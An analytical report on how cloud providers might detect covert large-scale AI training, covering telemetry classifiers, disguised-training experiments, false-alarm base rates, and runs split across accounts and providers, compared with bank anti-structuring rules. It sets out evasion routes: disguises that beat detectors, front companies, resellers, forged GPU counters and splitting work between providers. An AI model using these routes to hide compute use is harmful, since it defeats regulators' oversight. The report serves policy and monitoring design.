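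Power use alone may reveal a good deal about a customer's work. Gargiulo and Kulp used it to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work on a single H200 GPU with 97% accuracy, but their probe took ten million readings a second, far more than ordinary monitoring does.

Confidential computing may matter most after a provider has become suspicious. With an ordinary virtual machine, a provider that receives a court order may be able to copy the memory or disk and find out what the customer was doing. With a properly sealed machine, it can only cut off the service or ask the customer for an explanation. Choosing confidential computing is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because hospitals and banks have ordinary reasons to want it. The same hardware could in principle help an honest customer prove facts about a training run, such as which data it used, without revealing the rest, but Heim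 and colleagues say that nobody has yet fully validated such proofs in production.

A reseller makes it harder for a cloud provider to tell who is using its machines. If a reseller rents 3,000 chips and sublets them, the provider's records of hardware and hours remain accurate, but the name on the account is the reseller's. The bill is the same whether the reseller has twenty small clients or one large one. The provider could distinguish these cases by network traffic, because machines working on one job exchange data with each other and machines belonging to separate clients generally don't. But it would learn only that a large client exists. The client's name is in the reseller's records, or in those of a second reseller further down the chain. Similarly, when a company sells access to its own AI model, the cloud provider sees the company's servers but has no direct relationship with the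 people who send requests to them.

A large customer could hide a job within its normal heavy use. If a developer rents 100,000 H100s and its usage varies by 5% from week to week, a hidden job on 2,900 of them is smaller than that variation. Comparing the developer's usage with its own past would not help if the job had been running from the start. A classifier that recognises training would not help either, because the provider already knows that the developer trains models. The provider would need a list of the developer's declared runs and a way to match each one to particular machines.

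*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises a related doubt about inference. Using AI to search for software vulnerabilities might require a lot of inference, but it is uncertain whether that amount would stand out to a cloud provider, or continue to stand out as ordinary use grows.

### What providers look for

Heim and colleagues distinguish record keeping, in which a provider stores information, from verification, in which it examines that information to check a customer's claims. Providers routinely keep records but examine them mainly for their own purposes: billing, marketing, maintenance, meeting legal duties, and detecting fraud, abuse and security risks.

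Cloud providers most obviously scrutinize payment, because a stolen card or an unpaid invoice costs them money directly. New accounts typically start with a low GPU limit, which also caps the bill a fraudster can run up. Providers share information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, so competitors already have a channel for sharing information about bad payers. That channel is not designed to add up the FLOP used by a customer who buys from several providers and pays them all on time.

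Abuse usually means harm that reaches someone outside the account, such as spam or attacks on other computers. Some laws also require providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material. Providers watch especially for cryptocurrency mining because it is a common way to make money from stolen computing power. Amazon's GuardDuty and Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection, security services that customers can switch on, look for signs of it such as mining software or traffic to mining networks. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites 2019 research that used hardware performance counters to find covert mining.

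These checks could well catch a thief who runs an AI model on somebody else's account, especially if the thief also trips a payment or security alarm. They are much less likely to catch a front company that rents its own machines, pays its invoices and attacks nobody. Its training job does not resemble mining, and a security service that the company controls will send any alarm to the company.

A cloud provider can run its service without knowing whether a job matches the purpose the customer gave the sales team, whether the job's total computation has crossed a legal threshold, or whether two customers belong to the same project. These facts matter for detecting covert computing, but no one at the provider is obviously responsible for establishing them. Monitoring done for other reasons can come close to revealing them. Google's service for finding slow machines, as Ahmed and Kumar describe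 it, observes network traffic and builds a live map of how the machines in a job communicate. Such a map could show that a reseller's 3,000 chips were working as a single cluster, but an engineer looking for a slow machine has no reason to report that.

Heim and Egan acknowledge that providers usually carry out thorough checks before a very large deal, but add that some companies follow only the letter of the law and that directors' duty to maximise profits reinforces this. Outside pressure can change what a provider examines. In 2025, press reports rather than routine monitoring led Microsoft to investigate and then restrict an Israeli military unit's use of its cloud.

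## Experiments on recognising disguised AI training

To check whether a customer's job matches its stated purpose, a provider would have to infer what the job is from telemetry. Two experiments from 2026 tested how well this works when the customer tries to disguise the job. Both focused on distinguishing training from all other workloads, because the legal thresholds count the computation used in training.

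### Why training leaves a physical signature

Running a model to answer a question is called inference. It uses only a forward pass, in which data moves through the model from input to output. After the forward pass, training also has a backward pass, in which the software works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and a weight update, in which it changes the parameters.

The backward pass takes more work than the forward pass. In a typical layer of the model, the forward pass needs one matrix multiplication. The backward pass needs two, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to work out how the layer's own parameters should change. Each multiplication costs about two operations per parameter for every token, so the total for training is

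2 (forward pass) + 4 (backward pass) = 6 operations per parameter per token

compared with 2 for inference. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the model over it once.

For a fixed amount of text, training takes three times as much arithmetic as inference, and Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, who carried out one of the two experiments in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, think no evader can avoid this. But a provider generally doesn't know how much text its customer has processed, and an inference service that handles three times as much text does the same amount of arithmetic. The level of power draw doesn't show whether a job is training either. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, a collection of power measurements from GPUs, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that heavier work raises a chip's power only until it reaches its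 limit, after which the job takes longer. Rahman and Tajdari also compared arithmetic with memory traffic in 286 jobs that involved no training, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training.

The pattern of power use over time is more informative. Wang and colleagues measured power ten times a second in 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and in 405 runs of inference. Fine-tuning repeatedly produced a short burst of high power in the forward pass, then a longer, more uneven stretch in the backward pass. Whenever the software paused to save a copy of the model, power fell almost to the idle level. During inference, the model processed each prompt at high power and then generated the answer token by token at lower power, because the chip spent much of that time waiting for memory. Under steady demand, inference power never fell to the idle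 level.

Large training jobs add a further sign, because thousands of chips can raise and lower their power together when they stop to combine their results before each weight update. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on cloud data centres in which these shared peaks left training clusters with only about 3% of their power capacity to spare. Inference clusters had about 21%, presumably because separate requests peak at different times. The swings strain the electricity grid, which gives operators an innocent reason to smooth them out. As more operators do so, the signal at a facility's meter may weaken.

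### Earlier detectors for supercomputers and laptops

Researchers first tried to recognise other kinds of workload from physical signals. In 2014, scientists were caught mining digital currency on a US National Science Foundation supercomputer. With such misuse in mind, Copos and Peisert (*Catch Me If You Can*, 2020) attached one power sensor to a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They ran twelve scientific programs and trained software to recognise them. At best, 97% of the software's identifications were correct (its precision), and it caught 95% of real cases (its recall). It did less well on some programs when several ran at once, and the researchers did not test it against users who tried to mask their work.

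A supercomputer centre can also treat an unfamiliar power pattern as suspicious in itself, which a cloud provider can't do because its customers run whatever they like. Copos and Peisert say that 10 to 50 applications often account for 60–80% of a supercomputer centre's work, and users have to list the programs they expect to run.

Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, looked for covert mining on two laptops, using counters built into the processors. Their classifier distinguished the mining of eleven currencies from eleven ordinary tasks, including video calls and games, almost perfectly, and five seconds of readings were enough. But a profile made on one model of processor did not work on another. Gangwal and Conti (2020), in *Cryptomining Cannot Change Its Spots*, used the magnetometer in an ordinary smartphone to detect mining with an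 average precision of over 88%, without any access to the computer's own measurements.

Gangwal and colleagues expected miners to have little interest in evasion, since the extra work slows the mining and reduces the profit. This argument applies only partly to AI training, because a state that wants a model for its own use rather than for profit might well pay several times the normal price to disguise the training.

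### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested how much a provider could learn from the telemetry that is easiest to collect. Nvidia's GPUs report nine measurements on request without slowing the job: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the flow of data in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. The researchers collected these once a second in 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that were disguised, and 352 were inference. The other 185 covered tasks such as scientific simulation, video processing and mining.

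Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to averages, variations and repeating patterns in the readings. The researchers tested the classifier on half-minute stretches from runs they had held back, and it was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

The paper introduces these figures as results without disguises, but they cover 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, so they mix ordinary and disguised jobs. The classifier may therefore have learned from other runs of the same disguise. A covert customer would look for a disguise that the provider has no examples of. To test such cases, Rahman and Tajdari sorted the disguises into twenty families, left out one family at a time, trained the classifier on the rest, and measured how much of the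 missing family it still caught.

| What the researchers tested | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Held-back runs from the whole collection | 98.2% |
| Unseen disguises, mean of 18 families | 95.2% |
| Unseen disguises, mean of all 20 families, including two designed with knowledge of the detector | 92.2% |
| Unseen disguises of training on several GPUs, lowest of four families | 99.6% |
| Unseen disguises designed with knowledge of the detector | 43% and 87% for the two families |

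The two means weight every family equally, but a covert customer would not pick a disguise at random. Five of the twenty families had detection rates below 90%. Even among the eighteen that did not depend on inside knowledge, the classifier caught the most successful one only 59% of the time, so a customer with some skill and a few GPUs to practise on could evade detection much more often than the averages suggest.

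Access to the detector gave the evader a large but temporary advantage. The informed disguises initially escaped the classifier up to 94% of the time, but it caught all of them after the researchers added examples to its training data. The researchers had these examples because they had run the disguised jobs themselves. A real provider would first have to uncover a disguised job in some other way, so a disguise that worked could go on working for a long time.

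The results for several GPUs are the most encouraging for a provider, since any large training run needs many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute them to the distinctive communication between the chips, which an evader has to mask as well as each chip's own activity. The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware, unlike the mining profiles from the two laptops. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99% of the time. The training data had to be varied, because classifiers trained on a single consumer card often got more than half of the data-centre cases wrong.

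A smaller test suggests that a provider could detect disguised training better by also measuring a machine's total power use. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's power readings with the power drawn at the wall socket. The wall figure was 68–80 watts higher for ordinary jobs and 180–230 watts higher for several of the disguises, which made the main processor work harder in a way the GPU's readings did not show.

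### A probe on the power cable

In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp measured only electric current, but at very high speed. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models, each during inference and three forms of training, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished inference, training and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on models absent from its training data.

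The probe took ten million readings a second, but when the researchers reduced the data to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only to just under 95%. Most of the useful information is in slow changes of current, the clearest of which occurs during the weight update. The chip then reads and rewrites a great many parameters but does little arithmetic with each, so memory speed limits it and its power draw briefly drops.

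Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. Their classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. For the hardest disguise, the detection rate was between 48% and 88%, a 95% interval that reflects how much the models differed. Adding a rule that checks directly for the weight update raised detection to at least 98%.

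The researchers designed the rule knowing this disguise, so that last figure is not quite a result for an unseen one. They also set the rule's sensitivity so that it caused no extra false alarms in their ordinary recordings, but it did cause some in recordings they had kept out of this adjustment. The improvement is still important because it shows that the signal contained evidence the first classifier had missed.

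Gargiulo and Kulp compare the two experiments directly, but they give the earlier study's overall accuracy, 98.2%, as its average for unseen disguises. The averages for unseen disguises were 95.2% and 92.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest disguise resembles the one that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43% of the time, so a fast probe may well be better at detecting it. However, the two teams used different jobs and hardware, so only a test of both methods on the same runs could establish how much better.

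The disguises cut training speed by between 28% and 69% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp list the slowdown. A disguised job therefore needs between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many chip-hours. A 10^25 FLOP run that would cost $19 million at the October rental price would then cost between $26 million and $62 million, and finishing it in 100 days would take between 4,000 and 9,400 H100s instead of 2,900. The customer can hide what the chips are doing only by renting more of them, and the extra chips appear in the provider's billing records. This trade-off protects against large covert runs much better than small ones, because a customer who needs 290 chips could rent 950 and still attract little attention.

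### How many alarms would be false

If covert training is rare, false alarms will far outnumber real cases even at a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Suppose that one workload in 10,000 is covert training and that the other 9,999 involve no training at all. The detector would raise

9,999 × 0.0306 ≈ 306 false alarms

for a single real case. Only about one alarm in 310 would be correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, by contrast, 97 alarms in every hundred were correct, because training made up 62% of the runs. Statisticians call the failure to allow for this difference the base-rate fallacy. If an employee needed two hours to look into each alarm, the 306 false ones would take up more than three months of full-time work.

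The table gives the number of false alarms for each real case at other rates.

| Share of workloads that are covert | 3.06% false positives | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 306 | 100 | 10 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A provider can move to the right by adjusting the detector, which gives a probability of training rather than a yes or no. Flagging only the most certain cases reduces false alarms but lets more disguised jobs through.

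Measuring each job again could also reduce false alarms, but only to the extent that the errors are independent. If they were fully independent, an innocent job would have about a 0.09% chance of two false alarms in a row (0.0306 × 0.0306). The 306 false alarms would shrink to nine, and a third measurement would leave fewer than one. An undisguised training job would still have a 97% chance of triggering all three alarms. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. An inference job that resembles training in one measurement will probably resemble it in the next, because the customer is running the same program. If the false alarms all came from the same 3% of innocent jobs, repeated measurements would not remove them.

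Continuous monitoring would also produce many false alarms. A 90-day rental contains about 259,000 half-minute stretches. If 3.06% of an innocent job's stretches looked like training, the job would set off about 7,900 alarms, so a rule that acted on any single alarm would accuse every customer. The provider would instead have to judge each job by the share of its stretches that looked like training. If this was 3% for an innocent job and 43% for a well-disguised one, an hour of readings would be enough to tell them apart. But the 43% could also mean that the classifier always catches some disguised jobs and always misses others, and then watching for longer would not help. The runs in the experiment averaged less than three minutes, too short to show what happens over days.

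Both classifiers recognise AI training, but most training is lawful, and the provider is looking for training that someone has concealed. Better accuracy cannot solve this problem. Suppose that, of 10,000 workloads, 2,000 are declared training, 7,999 are something else, and one is covert training that its owner describes as inference. A perfect detector would flag 2,001 jobs, so the result becomes useful only once the provider removes the customers who have declared that they train models. With the real error rate, that would leave about 245 false alarms and one genuine case, which the provider might miss.

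The size of the job is a better filter. If only 50 of the 7,999 innocent customers rent more than 1,000 chips, the provider can expect one or two false alarms and could ask the flagged customers to explain their use. The base-rate problem among customers who have not declared any training is therefore manageable for the largest runs but severe for runs of a few hundred chips.

### Whether the readings are genuine

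Everything so far assumes that the readings are true. Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader: a cloud customer who controls the software on rented machines but not the provider's systems or hardware, and a hardware owner who wants to deceive an outside regulator. They say the detector works against an owner only if it takes its readings from a source that the owner cannot alter. The chip must also sign the readings, so that nobody can substitute those of an innocent job or replay old ones, and the regulator must be able to verify that the monitoring software is the version it approved.

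Today's chips do not meet these conditions. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no tamper-evident record of its use, and that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. A cloud provider, too, would have to collect the nine readings through a channel the customer cannot control before it could use them as evidence.

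An external probe avoids the forgery problem because it measures the current directly. But the auditor needs physical access, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that someone would probably have to monitor the site continuously. The probe also needs protection against tampering. A cloud provider could do this more easily than a regulator, since it owns the building and can install what it likes. Fitting a probe to each of 29,000 GPUs would take a lot of work, but a provider could start by sampling a few of the machines in each big job.

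Monfared and colleagues tested a method for cases in which neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted. A challenger sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy with other work. On a T4, an older Nvidia chip, the average time was 19 seconds when nothing else was running, 33 seconds alongside a small language model and 52 seconds alongside a larger one. The time also depends heavily on luck, so the challenger has to send many puzzles, which uses electricity and computing power. A late answer shows that the chip is doing something else, but not whether it is training. The researchers present the measurements as rough indicators rather than proof.

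*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a far more intrusive system. It would capture evidence that identifies each forward pass and links it to the hardware and time at which it ran, and separate trusted machines would repeat the computations. A verifier would then rely much less on guesses from power patterns. The operator would have to accept physical monitoring and machines cut off from outside networks. A government might require this of a few declared sites, but an ordinary cloud customer would be unlikely to accept it.

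### From eight GPUs to a data centre

The largest machine in either experiment had eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari trained models of up to 70 billion parameters, and Gargiulo and Kulp's models had between 4 and 21 billion. Leading models are often much larger, and developers train them on thousands of servers, connected by a different kind of network from the one inside a single server. Rahman and Tajdari expect large-scale training to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication. That seems plausible, and Kimpson and colleagues' results for whole facilities are consistent with it, but those results came from simulated readings.

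The ordinary jobs were also simpler than those in a real data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain only the processing of whole prompts, not the token-by-token generation that takes up much of a chatbot's time. Rahman and Tajdari did not include services with many simultaneous users. Neither team reports running reinforcement learning, which developers now use widely and combines the two activities that the classifiers try to separate. Both experiments used only Nvidia chips, although Google, Amazon and Huawei have large numbers of their own.

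Some of these gaps could make detection harder in practice, and others could make it easier. Researchers devised the disguises in limited time and mostly with standard software. A well-funded evader could rewrite the low-level programs that run on the chip, which Rahman and Tajdari did not attempt. But a provider could combine chip readings with network traffic and server power, and the evader would have to keep all three consistent.

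Neither experiment was a field trial. A convincing trial would run the detector for months on a provider's real customers, with a known number of disguised training jobs among them, and count both detections and false alarms. Several providers would have to take part, because a customer can split a training run among them, and each would then have to recognise training from only its own share of the machines.

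## Work split across accounts and providers

A US bank must file a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Someone with $45,000 to hide can avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of five days. This is the original form of structuring, and it is illegal in the US even if the money was legally earned. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* explains that banks add up a customer's cash transactions within one business day, even across different locations or accounts. They can miss deposits spread over several days or several banks. Partly for this reason, banks must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

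A cloud customer can split a training run in much the same way. It can train the model partway on one account, save it, and continue on another. Or it can use several groups of machines in parallel, which each train a copy of the model on different data and periodically combine their changes.

### What one provider can link

A provider has good ways to link accounts on its own platform that belong to the same customer. The accounts may share a bank card, a device or a login location. Even if they don't, a customer who continues a training run under a second name has to transfer the half-trained model, and the second job starts soon after the first ends, on similar hardware. If the accounts split the run and work in parallel, they exchange data throughout, and the provider can measure how much passes between their machines on its network.

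Most of these signs disappear when a customer splits work between two providers that don't share records. If the work moves from one to the other, the first provider sees a customer leave with a large file and the second sees a new customer arrive with one. The same happens when an honest customer switches to a cheaper supplier. For work that runs at both providers at once, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that a provider could monitor how much data a group of machines exchanges with the outside and with which internet addresses, but predicts that detection will be challenging unless providers share information. Traffic to an address at a rival cloud company shows only that the customer uses two clouds, as many firms do.

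The traffic may also be infrequent. Copies of INTELLECT-1, a model trained openly over the internet in 2024, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, according to the same paper.

### A method for adding up the pieces

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a two-stage method. In the first stage, the provider labels each job based on its total operations, its speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between its machines. The label is "training" if the job exceeds set limits on all three measures or the customer declares it as training, and "potentially training" if it exceeds only one or two limits. Jobs below all three limits are labelled "non-training" and excluded from the second stage.

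The limit on total operations has to be much lower than the legal threshold to find pieces of a run. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP for a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The second stage adds up one customer's remaining jobs, first those that follow one another, then those that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and finally combinations of the two. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed exceeds the speed limit, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

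The speed limit depends on how long a secret training run would have to take before it stopped being a concern. Seferis and Fist choose three to four years, on the grounds that the field would have moved on by then. Three years contain about 95 million seconds, so the limit for a 10^26 run is

10^26 FLOP ÷ 95 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP per second

About 2,600 H100s reach that speed at 40% of peak. Suppose a customer uses the same name at two providers and runs a 100-day job on 2,000 H100s at each.

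| | Job A | Job B | Both together | Limit for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | none |
| Speed (FLOP per second) | 8 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 1.06 × 10^18 |
| Total after 100 days (FLOP) | 6.9 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

Each job passes 10^24 FLOP, so each is at least "potentially training", but neither would trigger an inspection alone. If the two exchange enough data, the method adds them together. Their combined total is still far below the legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but at their combined speed they would reach it in two years, so the customer goes on the list. If the same jobs ran one after the other, the speed would stay at 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second and the customer would need four years to reach the threshold. In that case, the customer would go on the list only once the total crossed it.

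The speed limit is the main check on a large run done in a hurry. A developer that uses 29,000 H100s to finish 10^26 FLOP in 100 days exceeds the limit elevenfold from the first day, even if it splits the run into twenty consecutive jobs. But the limit also flags every customer with more than about 2,600 busy H100s. With a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the figure would be about 260, which an ordinary AI start-up could easily reach. (Seferis and Fist use theoretical operations in the first stage, so a provider that assumed full peak speed throughout would flag even smaller customers.) They consider the unnecessary inspections manageable because so few companies can finance frontier training. That argument is reasonable at 10^26 FLOP but much weaker at 10^25.

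Choosing the data limit is harder. Seferis and Fist would multiply the model's size by the expected number of updates, then reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For a one-terabyte model that receives 100,000 updates, this gives 100,000 terabytes, or 100 after a thousandfold reduction. They describe even this reduced traffic as very large and detectable. But 100 terabytes spread over 100 days is only about 12 megabytes a second, and a busy website can easily send more. The volume would look odd mainly if the provider already suspected training, since a training job normally needs little outside contact. Even then, the developer could have an innocent reason, such as saving copies of its model with another company.

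*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* objects that the method fails if customers can pass off training as other work, which seems too strong, because the first stage sorts jobs by size. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can only add activity, not reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. A disguised job is therefore still classed as "potentially training", but so is a popular chatbot or a large weather simulation. The inspector still needs a classifier that resists disguise, or the customer's cooperation, to tell them apart.

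Seferis and Fist support the method by reasoning through the ways a customer might split a run. They did not test it on any provider's records, and they say public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. Nobody can therefore say what share of split runs it would catch or how many innocent customers it would flag. A provider would also have to settle practical details, such as how to treat finished jobs. The published procedure uses a list of running or booked jobs, so a long sequence of jobs would never add up to the total unless the provider also kept finished ones on the list.

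### The assumptions against today's market

The argument assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, that they can measure each job without reading its content, that they know who their customers are, that they share reports on large jobs with each other or with a regulator, and that the customer wants to finish within about 18 months. The measurement assumption mostly holds, since providers already collect most of the measurements. How well the other four hold varies a great deal.

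Well over ten companies almost certainly have 2,900 H100s to rent, which is enough for a tenth of the 10^26 run in the earlier calculations. Outside the five largest hyperscalers, the world had roughly 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though AI developers kept many of those for themselves. Heim and colleagues, however, thought it would be very hard even to identify more than ten providers with enough capacity to share a split run. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* puts the number of companies with enough capacity for frontier models at around a dozen, even counting those that would spread the work over several sites, but a company that could never host a whole run may easily host a tenth of one.

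Seferis and Fist say that the precise number isn't significant. That is true for the logic of the method, but the number matters for the reporting scheme, because every additional provider has to join and a covert customer will prefer those that don't. Heim and colleagues add that if training runs keep growing exponentially, a customer will need more and more providers to hide one. This makes it harder to hide a run that matches the frontier, but not one that aims for a fixed capability, which takes fewer chips every year.

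**Known customers.** The second stage starts from a single customer's identity, so if a covert actor registers five front companies, the provider checks each one separately and finds five modest customers. Seferis and Fist consider the names, card details and internet addresses that providers already collect to be sufficient, but a covert actor would falsify these records. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warns that shell companies can obscure who ultimately owns a customer, and expects malicious actors to keep trying.

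The method could partly get around this if the provider looked for data exchange between all large jobs on its network, whoever owns them, and then asked why two supposedly unrelated companies send each other so much data. Jobs run in sequence would be harder to link, because only one copy of the model has to pass between them.

The weakest assumption is that providers share reports, and Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers have only partly put this into practice. They see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the European Union and China would all have to take part. To protect privacy, providers could exchange customer identifiers instead of legal names. But every provider would have to assign the same identifier to the same customer, which is difficult if the customer uses a different subsidiary in each country.

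The US rule on remote access to chips partly addresses split work, because its threshold applies across linked data centres. National Law Review describes these as centres that share computing resources or workloads, and says the rule also covers access through an intermediary. Its article *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) adds that a digital link is enough, and that a data centre's failure to explain who owns its customers counts against the chip seller. Ten sites working on one job could well count as linked. However, the seller's duty depends on what it knows, and a company supplying one of the sites has no obvious way to find out about the other nine. The rule's terms also don't cover data centres inside the United States.

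**A deadline.** The fastest-moving parts of the industry support this assumption strongly. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a formula for the longest training run that makes sense before a later run, with better hardware and methods, would overtake it:

longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (growth of chip performance per dollar + growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of spending)

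Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. With current multiples of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, the limit is 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) years, or about four and a half months. If an international agreement slowed progress to the rates the paper considers plausible, the limit would be 740 days. Secret training would therefore have the most time under a strict agreement, when detecting it would matter most. The method would still work, because 740 days is shorter than the three years on which the speed limit is based. The time limit does not apply to a state that wants only one dangerous capability.

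### What still accumulates when the work is dispersed

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if training were split into parallel pieces that exchange almost no data. Detection would be even harder if each piece could be small. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* models this kind of training and finds that a developer could exceed existing and proposed training thresholds by spreading hardware across many small sites, at extra cost. Its larger estimates extrapolate far beyond any published experiment.

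Transformer's article treats dispersed training as less of a concern, but it notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer updates between chips than earlier stages of training do. If developers rely more on reinforcement learning, splitting the work will become easier.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a broader objection from a critic named Mueller. He argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing, so governing it would require total control over distributed computing infrastructure, which he calls at best unrealistic. This is a strong objection to rules that depend on large buildings, but it is less persuasive against detection in general, because dispersed training is less efficient and so needs more chips in total.

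The total spent on chips across all the accounts and providers could also reveal a build-up. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* calls purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars easily detectable when private companies make them in a market economy. This may overstate how easy detection is, since the authorities would first have to look for a common owner behind many orders. The argument is much weaker at the scale of 10^25 FLOP, where renting costs around $20 million.

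Staff are more likely to expose a project that owns its machines than one that rents them. An owner with hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair the machines at each site, any of whom could report the project. The same paper rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private organisations but of little use against states. It cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. A cloud customer avoids most of this exposure because the provider's staff install and repair the machines, and they may not know about the work done at other providers.

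Time is harder to save. A slow project needs fewer machines, but it gives investigators and unhappy employees more months to expose it. A fast one needs more sites or accounts at once.

### How well banks find structured money

Banks have had decades to build monitoring systems in every institution and a common authority that receives the results, both of which cloud providers lack. In the United States, that authority is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The table combines data from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024).

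| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Suspicious-activity reports filed, fiscal 2025 | 4.8 million |
| Reports of large cash transactions filed, fiscal 2025 | 21.5 million |
| Suspicious-activity reports that mention information sharing between institutions | about 65,500 (1.4%) |
| Tax-crime investigations opened in fiscal 2025 that began with a financial report | 11.7% |
| Tax-crime investigations opened in fiscal 2025 with such a report on the main subject | 88.6% |
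| Cash reports from 2014–2023 that law enforcement accessed in FinCEN's portal in those years | 5.4% |

The two most informative figures are for tax-crime investigations and come from the criminal branch of the US tax agency. In nearly nine investigations out of ten, some institution had filed a report involving the main subject, but only about one in nine began because of a report. The system is therefore much better at supplying evidence about existing suspects than at identifying new ones. Of the investigations that did begin with a report, 89% began with a suspicious-activity report, which relies on human or automated judgement about what looks wrong, and only 9% with a cash report, which is triggered by a fixed threshold. Yet banks filed more than four times as many cash reports.

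The share of reports that prove useful is unknown. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports help them, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones were worth filing. In a FinCEN survey, 86% of the users who replied said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the value of such results. The low access figure for cash reports isn't a false-alarm rate, because an unopened report may describe a real crime and filing a cash report doesn't imply suspicion. Without records of how cases ended, nobody can reliably calculate how often the monitoring is wrong.

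The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized or froze well under 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system. The estimate is old, and it is necessarily rough because nobody can count the laundered money that goes undetected.

A FinCEN programme for cyber-enabled fraud does far better. In fiscal 2025, it received reports of $363 million in stolen funds, and its partners froze half. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the programme deals only with thefts that someone has reported, and recovering the money depends on acting quickly. That difference matters for computing power, because a front company that pays for its own machines has no victim to report it.

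### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with banking is closest on information sharing between institutions, and the record there is discouraging. US law has long allowed financial institutions to exchange information about suspected money laundering, and more than 7,200 have registered to do so. Yet only 1.4% of suspicious-activity reports mention such an exchange. Cloud companies allowed to share information about their large customers might do so just as rarely, particularly since those are the customers their competitors most want to win.

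A second channel works better because investigators start with a suspect's name. Law enforcement agencies can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts or transactions for a suspect. In fiscal 2025, 1,065 requests covered 6,883 suspects and produced 64,259 matches, or about nine per suspect. If investigators knew which companies to ask about, a similar request to cloud providers could quickly piece together a training run split across accounts and providers, but it would do little to find a front company they didn't know about.

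In other ways cloud providers have an easier task than banks. Criminals can launder money in small amounts among hundreds of millions of ordinary payments, whereas a frontier run needs thousands of chips however the customer divides it. There are also far fewer large computing customers than bank customers, so an authority could question every one of them, which it could never do with the subjects of 4.8 million reports.

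Inflation has steadily tightened the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold, which the Treasury set in 1972. GAO calculates that an equivalent threshold in 2023 would have been about $72,880, and that adjusting for inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of cash reports in every year since 2014. A fixed FLOP threshold also captures more ordinary customers as computing gets cheaper, but it misses increasingly capable models as methods improve.

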